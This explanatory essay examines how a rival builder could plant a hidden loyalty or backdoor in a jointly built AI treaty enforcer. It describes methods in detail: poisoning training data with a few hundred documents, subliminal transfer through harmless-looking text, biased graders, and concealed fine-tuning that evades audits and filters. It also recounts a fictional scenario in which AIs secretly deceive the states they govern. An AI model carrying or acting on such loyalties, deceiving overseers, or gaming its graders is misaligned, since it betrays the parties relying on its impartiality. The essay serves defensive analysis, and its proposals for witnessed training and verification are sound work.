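# Hidden loyalties in an AI enforcer built jointly by rivals

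## What is a jointly built AI enforcer, and what would a hidden loyalty in one look like?

A jointly built AI enforcer is an AI system that rival states or companies make together to hold all of them to an agreement. It would take in evidence about what each party is doing, judge whether that party is complying, and act on the judgement, for instance by ordering an inspection or cutting off a supply of chips. The parties that make it, called its builders, are also subject to its rulings. There is no public record of anyone building one, though people have written about the idea since at least 2008, mostly in thought experiments and fiction. An obvious weakness is that one builder could secretly train the enforcer to favour that builder. Such a concealed disposition is a hidden loyalty, and the party it serves is its principal.

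### A court that the litigants build themselves

A company can sue another for breaking a contract, but no court could make a nuclear power comply with a ruling. Two rival nuclear powers may therefore decline to sign an agreement on mutual restraint even if both prefer it to a race, because neither can count on the other's restraint once cheating pays. An AI enforcer would do the job of such a court. The rivals would have to build it together, since they are unlikely to find a neutral party that both would trust to build it.

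In an early version of the idea, the parties are AIs rather than governments. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, and pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, or they can merge. For AIs, merging would mean building a third AI and giving it everything they own. If U_A and U_B are the scores that the two AIs assign to possible outcomes, the third would maximise a weighted average, w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B. The two AIs would have to check the third only while it was being built, which Dai thought much easier than checking what program an existing AI runs. He saw a difficulty for minds that cannot merge and must instead modify themselves under the supervision of a trusted third party, because no third party is left once there are only two blocs.

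Tim Freeman, who took part in the same discussions, proposed a way for one AI, A, to prove to another, B, what program it runs. A agrees to a replacement, A′. Both watch A′ being made and confirm that it runs the agreed program, and A then hands over its resources and shuts down. Dai pointed out in 2009 that two AIs could merge in the same way if B also gave its resources to A′ and shut down. He called this "secure joint construction". The program can protect whichever AI transfers first from losing everything. If B fails to transfer, A′ acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and if A fails to transfer, A′ acts exactly as B would have.

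A small game shows how much such a machine could achieve. Each of two players submits a plan for both players' moves, plus a fallback move for itself. The machine carries out the plans if they match and the fallback moves if they differ. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting, and game theorists call this amount its security level. If both submit "we both cooperate, and otherwise I defect", each gets 3. A player who submits a different plan faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to deviate. In general, such a machine can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its security level, provided that plans may include joint randomising, such as a shared coin toss.

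Everything there depends on the assumption that the machine runs the plan the players submitted. A hidden loyalty would violate that assumption. Dai acknowledged that the necessary technology was "being assumed into existence".

He returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he thought AIs would likely coordinate far more easily than people do. One corollary he drew is that an AI that lets a particular human shut it down or alter it could seemingly not merge with an AI that lacks the same arrangement. Similarly, if one builder of a joint enforcer has a right to correct it, the other has to worry that this right could be used to influence the enforcer.

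*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a sceptical reply from 2023, argues that future AIs may well have no explicit score that two of them could average, and that reading another AI's code would be like two people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. Dai also had a more general argument: designers can choose among many more kinds of mind than evolution could, and competition will reward the kinds that coordinate well. That may be right in the long run, but it doesn't help two governments that have to check one particular model. The sceptical reply also weakens Dai's 2008 claim that checking during construction is the easy case. Checking is fairly easy if construction means copying an agreed program, but present AI systems are produced by training, and watching that is a different task.

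### Consensus-1

The only detailed descriptions of a joint enforcer are fictional. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes three superhuman AIs that come close to war in December 2027. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have their own goals and an arsenal of conventional and biological weapons, while Elara-3 works for the United States. The three reach a settlement and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 will run on newly manufactured chips that can run nothing else. Until enough of those chips exist, states shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, because inspectors can verify a shutdown on the spot.

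The scenario has very little on how each designer knows that the others have slipped nothing into Consensus-1. The AIs trust it because they designed it, and afterwards they are fairly but not entirely certain that it has the goals they intended. No designer inspects another's contribution. An earlier episode gives some idea of how an inspection might go. The US Department of Energy gives isolated copies of Elara-3 and Agent-4 each other's memories and logs and has them test each other for a week. Agent-4 has doctored its logs beforehand and casts suspicion on Elara-3, and the human scientists get ambiguous results.

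Consensus-1 has a hidden loyalty, though the story's calm ending makes this easy to miss. The public treaty restrains AI development, but the AIs also build in a second agreement that divides outer space among them, with half going to Deep-2 and a quarter each to Agent-4 and Elara-3. Outside the AIs, only the top of the US government knows about this second agreement. China's leaders accept Consensus-1 as the monitor of a much narrower treaty and eventually lose power. The AIs that designed Consensus-1 honor their agreement with one another while jointly deceiving most of the states it governs. A real project could fail in the same way if two large builders hid an agreement from a third.

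The scenario is weak evidence about the real world. Its author reports that he tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He took the plot device from *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. In one passage of that story, the United States and China have both been working on technical means to enforce a deal, but neither government is convinced that those means can guarantee the other's honesty, and they sign nothing. That refusal seems at least as plausible a guess about real governments as the grand bargain.

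### Two neighbouring proposals

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes a more modest arrangement. Each state would still run its own AI agents for its own military or economic purposes, but would design them to follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. This would let a state commit its agents in advance, perhaps with less intrusive monitoring of its instructions to them. The article leaves open whether developers can build such agents reliably, who is legally responsible for their acts (it favours treating them as acts of the deploying state), and whether the agents should interpret treaties under the general rules of the Vienna Convention or under special rules with their own tribunal. Nobody would expect these agents to be impartial, since each openly works for its own state. A rival would worry instead that the treaty constraint might be a sham.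 The worry is worse with a jointly built enforcer, because both sides have agreed to act on its rulings as if it were impartial.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a laboratory, nicknamed OpenSeek, that would pool leading American and Chinese researchers and government money, train one base model, and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two states would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. The plan aims to end the AI race by giving both sides the same capability at the same time. It does not call for the model to judge anyone, but the laboratory would share a problem with the enforcer, since anything one side planted in the base model might survive in the other side's version.

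States can sign a treaty about AI without using AI to judge compliance. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, for example, requires each state to prevent dangerous development within its own borders and places some permitted work under international supervision.

### How training gives a model its behaviour

A large AI model is a mathematical formula with billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Training adjusts the weights from random starting values, and nobody writes them by hand.

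The longest stage is pretraining. The developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. If it gave probability p to the fragment that actually came next, its error at that point, the loss, is −log p. This is zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Calculus then shows which way to nudge each weight to make the loss smaller:

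new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

After training on trillions of fragments of text, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, along with whatever slant the text had.

Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of chosen examples. For an enforcer, these might be past disputes, each with the verdict that the builders consider right. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. An enforcer might practise on thousands of simulated violations at this stage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, group both stages as post-training. They suspect that post-training data gets less rigorous vetting than pretraining data. For an enforcer, post-training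 data should get the more rigorous vetting, because the enforcer's standard for a fair verdict would come largely from post-training.

During training, the developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, and record the loss at each. Crude damage to the weights shows up as a sudden jump in the loss. A more serious danger is that someone could replace the legitimate weights with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. To guard against this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums (short fingerprints computed from a file) and signed checkpoints at every stage.

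An enforcer is therefore hard to inspect the way one inspects ordinary software. To make a conventional program favour one country, a programmer has to write an instruction that does so, and a reviewer may find it. A model's weights contain no such readable instruction. The builders can agree on every line of the training code and still end up with a biased enforcer, because its behaviour also depends on the data and the scoring.

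### Open bias, backdoors and hidden loyalties

A model with an open bias favours the same side whenever a certain subject comes up. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying kind of planted behaviour, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking politically sensitive questions.

A backdoor is a fixed hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. One of their examples is an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking and then fails to engage the target. Testers who never show it the marking will see it work normally. Backdoors are rigid because somebody has to present the trigger and training fixes the response in advance.

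*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The definition should also require, for a reason explained below, that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. Such loyalties vary in how often they operate, from one rare situation to every opportunity, and in how much latitude the model has, from a single set action to whatever it judges most useful to the actor it serves. The narrowest hidden loyalties are close to backdoors, while a model with a broad one behaves more like a human mole, who needs no code word and works out for himself what would help.

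Banerjee and Aarne think the difference between a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is mainly how capable the model is. The same tampering with the data might give a weak model a crude slant but dispose a strong one to plan on the principal's behalf. They judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence and situational awareness for a sophisticated loyalty, and might soon acquire both. Broad loyalties remain a forecast, but researchers have already trained narrow ones into openly available models, and auditors who could see only inputs and outputs missed some of them.

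### Two ways to favour the North

Suppose that two states, North and South, agree to cap the computing power that any data centre may devote to training AI, and build an enforcer to police the cap. It reads electricity meters and thermal satellite images and estimates the chance that a site is over the limit. Above 30 per cent, it orders an inspection. (The agreement and the figures are invented.)

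In one version, North has trained the enforcer to be consistently lenient toward northern sites. When the enforcer would estimate 35 per cent for a southern site, it estimates 27 per cent for a northern site with the same reading and offers a reasonable explanation, such as a hot week or a faulty meter. South cannot fault any single ruling because the readings are ambiguous.

South can look for bias by counting inspections. If the enforcer orders them in 40 of South's first 100 ambiguous cases and 30 of North's, South has little more than a suspicion, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. After 1,000 cases a side, the same ten-point gap would be nearly five standard errors wide, and chance would no longer be a serious explanation. By then, North would have had 100 fewer inspections than South. North could also argue that its sites differ, with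 older meters or a colder climate. Testers can check this by giving the enforcer identical readings twice with the states' names exchanged, provided that the enforcer treats a test as it would treat a real case. So bias is "easy to detect" only where testers can repeat a case as often as they like and hold everything else equal.

In the other version, North wants help only once. The enforcer rules evenly for years, and South relies on it because of that record. Then a border crisis comes, northern data centres go far over the cap, and the enforcer classes the readings as a sensor failure and waits three days for better data. South has no pattern of biased rulings to find, because there is only one. A test would have had to imitate the crisis well enough to set off the behaviour. South could not have found the trigger by searching for a code word, because the trigger was the crisis itself.

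### When nobody planted it

South could not tell from a tilt in the rulings who put it there, or whether anyone did. The position paper on secret loyalties cites the case of Grok 4, which in July 2025 systematically consulted the views of Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the model, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended, and said it emerged because the model could identify xAI as its maker.

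That explanation may well be true, but an outsider who had seen only the answers could not have told an accidental slant from one planted deliberately, which is why the definition of a hidden loyalty has to include intent. An enforcer could pick up an accidental slant in the same way. Its pretraining text might be mostly in one side's language, its sensor models might work best at the sites where engineers first calibrated them, and its example verdicts might reflect one legal tradition. Banerjee and Aarne point out that people disagree about what neutrality means, and that a slant is hard to trace to particular examples when a model has learned from trillions of fragments.

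Signs of concealment, such as data missing from the declared record or a training run that one side never mentioned, would be better evidence of intent. A tilt that appears only when the stakes for one party are high would also be suspicious, but less conclusive, because high-stakes cases are rare and a model may simply handle them badly. Because of this ambiguity, North might be accused of treachery over a badly calibrated meter, or could use that explanation as an excuse if it were guilty. The builders have to correct the tilt in either case, but they could settle whether anyone deserves punishment only from records of how the training went.

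### Why a builder is worse than an intruder

An outsider who wants to corrupt a model can pollute public text that its developers may later collect. Banerjee and Aarne describe this as a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering or how it affects the model if it does. An employee is better placed, with legitimate access and knowledge of what the monitoring misses. Executives are better placed still, since they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that is supposed to catch them.

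A government that helps build a joint enforcer has the employee's access and the executive's authority, along with its own resources. It supplies some of the data and engineers, and perhaps the chips. It also sits on the committee that writes the tests and decides when the enforcer has passed.

The usual deterrents are also weaker. A foreign state that breaks into a company risks diplomatic damage and retaliation, and a rogue employee risks prison. An engineer who tampers with the enforcer on his own government's orders has little to fear at home. In *AI 2027*, some of the people who could give an AI secret loyalties hold back because they worry that their allies would back out and betray them. That worry might restrain people in a company, but national intelligence services have long experience keeping small groups quiet.

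The hardest part is that each defender is also a suspect. In a single company, the leadership hopefully wants a model with no hidden loyalties, and security staff can treat everyone else as a possible threat. In a joint project, each builder is a possible threat to the other and also controls half of the defences, so neither can take the other's word that it has checked its own side. A joint project does have one advantage over a company that audits its own model, because each builder has a strong motive to catch the other and, if the agreement grants it access, can examine the data, code and machines for itself.

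## Could one builder plant a loyalty through the training data?

A builder could corrupt the enforcer without breaking into anything, because supplying training data is part of its job. In the invented case of North and South, each would supply sensor records from its own data centres, inspection reports, legal texts and example verdicts. Neither could read everything the other supplied. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that a model with five trillion weights would train on about 100 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). One person reading 250 words a minute in office hours would need roughly two and a half million years to read them all.

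Researchers have planted simple hidden behaviours through training data, sometimes with very few examples and sometimes with examples that look harmless. None of their experiments has produced a flexible loyalty to a state.

### A few hundred documents

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. That would make large models fairly safe, since even a tiny percentage of their training text is more than most attackers could write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models got clean text in proportion to their size, and the rest, all at the smaller sizes, got half or double that amount. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned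 documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The pattern held in smaller experiments with a trigger that switched the model from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

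So South cannot protect itself by diluting North's contribution with clean text. The result has limits. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards, so applying the result to an enforcer with trillions is an extrapolation, though the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to be harder to poison.

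### Does later training wash it out?

A final stage of training on verdicts that both sides have approved might not remove a loyalty that one builder planted earlier. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested this kind of problem with backdoored models that they called sleeper agents. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the planted behaviour could persist through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it looked clean in evaluation but still had the backdoor.

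Evidence since then is mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive. One team found that gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived two common kinds of post-training, but only in models of up to seven billion weights. Hubinger's team saw more persistence in larger models, but had planted its backdoors after pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' own language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not explain. North therefore could not be sure its backdoor would last, and South would be unwise to rely on further training to remove it.

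### Examples that look harmless

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an odder effect, which they named subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers became fond of owls too, but only if both models had started from the same weights. To explain why, they suppose that the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is the small change that made the teacher fond of owls. Under suitable conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with d.

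A teacher model can pass on abilities this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), which also covers backdoors, a student model got better at counting letters by training on its teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student with a different base model than the teacher's showed no measurable improvement, scoring 9.5 per cent against 9.3 for a comparison model.

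The shared-base condition is reassuring for an enforcer that starts from fresh random weights, since neither builder would own a model with the same base, but the condition has turned out to be less strict than it looked. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models with different starting weights, different training text and even different architectures. Most of their models were very small, with 160 million weights, and most of the effects were also very small. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students beat every comparison model, and among those the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of text, 19 per cent beat every comparison model, and the median rise was 0.8 points, though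 one student gained 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through number sequences between OLMo and Qwen, two families of openly available models.

Ordinary prose seems to transmit more of a model's preferences than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a model a liking for the United Kingdom, had it answer everyday questions, and removed every answer in which they could detect the country or the liking. One remaining answer was "59°", in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius. Models from other families still picked up the liking when trained on the remaining answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with other targets, including Ronald Reagan. In three additional models, the share of answers naming him as a favourite ranged from 6 to 96 per cent, compared with zero after clean training.

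All of this needs a teacher model, but Betley and colleagues showed in December 2025 that a hidden behaviour can also come from examples that are each harmless on their own. In Banerjee and Aarne's summary, a model can learn both a trigger and the response to it by generalising, so neither has to appear in the data. A reviewer could therefore approve every example verdict on its merits and still let through a set that teaches the enforcer a rule found in none of them.

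### The distance to a loyalty

A model needs far more to act on a flexible loyalty than to carry out a backdoor. According to the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model must have some idea of who the principal is and what would help, notice opportunities, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of exposure. To serve North this way, the enforcer would have to recognise a border crisis as a chance to help, even if nothing in its training had described one.

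Naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country falls far short of that. It may not even be a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies all favoured the thing in question, so the studies cannot show whether the student acquired the liking or only the concept. In a comment under *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, its author sees a similar gap in the work of Betley's team, because getting a model to play a known persona on cue is quite different from getting it to reason strategically for a principal.

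*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides the best available measure of how much harder it is to plant a loyalty than a fixed backdoor. A model fully learned a fixed backdoor within about 900 examples, whereas a narrow loyalty to one politician took about 60,000 conversations and still appeared in only about 70 per cent of the situations meant to trigger it. According to the essay on secret loyalties, the probable need for more data gives defenders more chances to catch something. That helps against an outsider, who would struggle to get 60,000 examples into someone else's model, but a builder could include them all in a single delivery. The essay also argues that data for a loyalty should be conspicuous because it must concern the principal, but it would be less so in an enforcer's training data, where the builders' names would be on almost every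 page.

North might not need a loyalty. A single ruling that classes a violation as a sensor fault could be enough, and North will be submitting evidence to the enforcer for years, so it can present a trigger whenever it likes. Researchers have already planted backdoors that come close to what North would need, although nobody has tested one in a system that weighs evidence and gives reasons.

### Joint selection and vetoes

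The simplest safeguard is for the builders to choose the sources together and agree how much to take from each. A cap on each builder's share would help somewhat against the method of Draganov and colleagues, because its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. With that method, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A cap would do almost nothing against an attack that needs only 250 documents, because the percentage hardly matters there. A lottery would be better. If each builder offered ten times as much text as the project needed, and a joint random draw picked one document in ten, a builder that wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to offer about 2,500, which would give the other side ten times as many chances to find one.

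Using only public text would not remove the problem, because either state could have written some of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a case in which DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on text that a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, had put in public code repositories, and that text let users get round the model's safety rules. Old archives would be safer, since nobody was trying to corrupt an AI enforcer in 1995, but they contain very little about modern data centres.

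Unlike an inspection, a veto over each source lets South strike a source without finding anything wrong with it. This makes it one of the few safeguards that could work against harmless-looking data, whether from a teacher model or of the sort that Betley's team studied. But South has to suspect the right source, and it cannot strike sources that the project needs and only North can supply, such as the maintenance records of northern sites. Vetoes can also create the slant they are meant to prevent. Each side will want to strike whatever embarrasses it, and if North does this more skilfully, the enforcer may end up favouring North even if no document was poisoned. Requiring the builders to replace each struck source with a comparable one would help if they could agree on what is comparable.

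### Automated screening

Software can read what people cannot, and it does fairly well against poison that is visible in the text; Lamerton and Roger, for instance, found that a screening model picked out some of their poisoned examples. The trouble is scale. If a filter catches a fraction r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must insert

250 ÷ (1 − r)

A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents raises the number needed to 250,000. Assuming 1,150 tokens a document, Banerjee and Aarne put that at 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion. Using the average of 1,680 from Souly's team gives 420 million, which is still a tiny share. The filter will also flag some clean text, and if it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, the builders will have to discard or argue about some 100 billion tokens.

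There is much less fine-tuning data. Reading sixty thousand conversations at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Both builders should have people read all of it, since they could afford to.

Reading the data would not have caught "59°", however. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on their data and none stopped it consistently. The defences included giving a screening model a full description of the method and the target, and having another model rewrite every answer. A classifier they trained on the poisoned data sorted samples into five classes with about 30 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 20. One reason may be that part of the signal is in the statistics of the whole set, which would not show in any single document. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random ones that preserved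 only the frequency of each number, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in one family of small models, and 5 to 36 per cent in another.

Each builder should run its own filter on the training data, keep its workings secret from the other, and have the right to remove whatever it flags, because a shared filter could itself be compromised. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety filter. Banerjee and Aarne advise companies to keep their filters secret so that an insider cannot practise against them, though this secrecy makes a company somewhat less productive. Rivals would be inclined to keep their filters secret from each other anyway. The builders could also plant known bad samples in the data from time to time to check that the filters still catch them.

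### Fingerprints of the agreed dataset

Once both sides accept a dataset, each can compute and publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the files. If anyone later changes even a comma, the fingerprint no longer matches, which exposes tampering after the agreement. This doesn't directly address any of the experimental findings, because the fingerprint is computed from the dataset as accepted, including any poison already in it.

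In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson warns that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might create innocuous-looking data tailored to that model. The builders can prevent this by fixing the dataset before drawing the starting weights at random. North could not have made a teacher model from weights that did not yet exist. Investigators can also search the fixed dataset if the enforcer misbehaves years later and they know by then what to look for.

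Reinforcement learning fits this scheme badly because the model produces its own training examples during training. The builders can fingerprint the practice cases and the scoring program in advance, but not the answers the model has yet to generate. A fingerprint also can't show that the training run used only the agreed files. The builders would need records of the run itself for that.

### A ban on text from one party's models

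Since Cloud's effect and the transfer of liking through prose both depend on a teacher, the builders could refuse all text written by either side's models. This ban matters most if they save money by starting from one builder's existing model, because that builder could then have any number of teachers with the same base. The ban should also cover the enforcer's own checkpoints, because a builder that secretly altered a copy of one would have an ideal teacher. It would not keep out the 250 documents or the harmless examples of Betley's team, which people could write by hand.

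A ban that covers only text would miss a method that developers increasingly use, in which the student writes the training text itself and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student this way too, and that a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, gave about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. The rule therefore has to cover models that grade or score as well as models that write.

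A ban on machine-written text is harder to enforce, because nobody can tell by looking whether a person or a model wrote "59°", or what preferences that model had. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample, but South would have to take North's word for the records on northern data. South could trust the ban for text that is older than language models and for examples that its own people watched being written. AI companies also rely increasingly on machine-written text, so an enforcer trained without it might end up less capable than the systems it polices. Another option is to train separate models on separate data and have them vote, so that one builder's text would reach only some of the voters.

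### Davidson's research programme

Davidson's note, which is mainly about AI companies, considers three attacks: a loyalty that operates all the time, a loyalty that a password switches on, and a password that removes a model's safety restrictions. He thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. For an enforcer the danger would start earlier, since one false ruling at the right moment could be enough.

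He sorts the research by how good a company's security is. In Plan A, the company ensures that nobody can swap its deployed model, audits the finished model, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B leaves out the data tracking. Plan C is the audit alone, and he suspects the leading companies are at this stage now. He would put about 55 per cent of new research effort into Plan B, 40 into Plan A and 5 into Plan C. Plan B gets the most because companies may have to rely on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, although he doubts that it will be good enough. The builders of a joint enforcer would write their rules from scratch, so neither seems to have a reason to accept less than Plan A.

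Forethought proposes experiments in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to detect or remove it. The planting team gets increasing advantages until it wins, and then the defenders try to catch up. Davidson wants to know, among other things, whether attackers who have seen the audit methods can reliably evade them, and whether innocuous-looking data can teach a sophisticated behaviour, such as inserting a flaw only where a reviewer would probably miss it. The second question matters more for a joint project. If innocuous-looking data can do this, screening and joint reading lose most of their value against a builder, and the parties would have to rely on vetoes and on knowing where the data came from.

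He also asks whether defenders could train out a password-triggered loyalty without knowing the password, since they get to train the model last. Inside a company it is usually clear who the defender is, but in a joint project both builders would want to run the last round of training, and whichever did would also have the last chance to plant something. They would have to run that round together, on a dataset small enough for both to read.

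## Could witnesses prove that no training stage was concealed?

Even if North and South have agreed on a dataset and nobody has poisoned it, North could give the enforcer a hidden loyalty by secretly training it on something else too. Witnesses could make this very hard if both builders watch the whole run, from the drawing of the starting weights to the installation of the finished file. South can establish much less if it arrives later and has only the weights and North's account of how they were produced.

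### What could be hidden

North could add an extra round of fine-tuning after the declared training ends. Lamerton and Roger made their narrowly loyal models by fine-tuning finished ones, the largest with 32 billion weights. Such a round takes very little computing power. If it used 60,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each, machines that needed a hundred days for 100 trillion tokens could process all 60 million tokens in about five seconds. An electricity meter would not reveal so short a run, but the weights would no longer match the last checkpoint that both sides saw.

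North could also train a model before the witnessed run and pass it off as a fresh random one. A random network gives roughly equal probability to every possible next token, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 its loss starts near 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. An undisguised trained model would start far lower, but North could disguise the model to pass this check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) warn in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that statistical tests of whether starting weights look random are loose enough for a cheat to exploit. And if the builders openly start from one side's existing model, witnesses to the later run will know nothing about that model's past.

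In reinforcement learning, North could bias the grader, the person or program that scores the model's answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a deliberately biased one. In simplified form:

biased score = ordinary score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the favoured feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the size of the bonus. In an enforcer, the favoured feature might be leniency toward northern sites. North might not need to change the grader's code, since *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that poisoned ratings can train a grader to favour particular political entities. The favouritism leaves a trace in the grader's scores, which survives only if the builders keep them.

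One party's AI agents could also tamper with the training through the code they write. Banerjee and Aarne expect that a misaligned AI would have ample opportunity to tamper with its successor's training, because AI companies already use their models for programming and many want to automate AI research itself. They cite a report by the creator of Claude Code, a programming agent, that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. Agents that write part of the enforcer's training program might be working for North, or for no government at all. Both sides can read the code, but a flaw that gives some examples too much weight could pass for an ordinary mistake.

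North could also run the training as agreed and then deliver a different model file. If the substitute performed as well as the real model, a mismatched fingerprint might be the only evidence of the swap.

### A witnessed run, step by step

The builders first agree on the training program, the data, the settings and any grader, and publish a commitment to every file. They then need a random seed, the number from which a computer derives the "random" choices in training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. Neither side should choose the seed alone.

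They can draw it together, much as two people might toss a coin by telephone. North picks a long random number r_N and South picks r_S. At first each publishes only a fingerprint, where H is the fingerprinting function:

c_N = H("North", r_N)

c_S = H("South", r_S)

Once both fingerprints are public, both sides reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its fingerprint. The joint number is

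r = r_N ⊕ r_S

The sign ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either side chose its number at random, every value of r is equally likely, whatever the other side chose. Including the names stops one side from copying the other's fingerprint and then its number, which would always give zero. The numbers have to be long, say 256 bits, or a computer could find them by fingerprinting every possibility.

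The party that reveals second sees the result first and can refuse to reveal if it dislikes the result. It is hard to see what North would gain by refusing, since nobody can tell how a seed will turn out without training on it. Still, the builders should treat a refusal as a breach of the agreement rather than toss again.

Choi and colleagues devised a way to tie the seed to the dataset. With d₁ to d_a as the documents and ∘ meaning "joined end to end", the seed is

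s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

In their version, a single trainer picks the last input to the seed, a 32-bit number. Two rivals would use the joint number r instead. Changing one character in one document then changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. A cheat therefore can't tailor documents, or their order, to push the weights in a chosen direction.

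Both builders now expand the seed into starting weights on their own computers and compare fingerprints, which takes little effort. As training proceeds, they add an entry to a log at every step i:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ∘ H(batch i) ∘ H(weights after step i))

Each log entry depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can alter or remove one without changing every later entry. Each side keeps its own copy of the log. Full checkpoints are large (five trillion weights at two bytes each take up ten terabytes), so the builders would save them only occasionally.

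When training ends, the builders fingerprint the final weights and compare the result with a fingerprint of the file on the machines where the enforcer will run. The two may differ innocently because engineers usually compress or convert a model to make it run efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists such optimisations among the difficulties of keeping an audit trail. The builders would have to witness this step as well and repeat the comparison after every update. They should also fingerprint the program that runs the weights, since altering it could change the enforcer's rulings.

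The log alone shows only that nobody has changed the record since making it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a similar ledger, states that checking the ledger does not verify that the training was executed correctly. North's software could in principle log something other than what North's machines did, so South also needs a way to test whether the entries are true.

### Training transcripts

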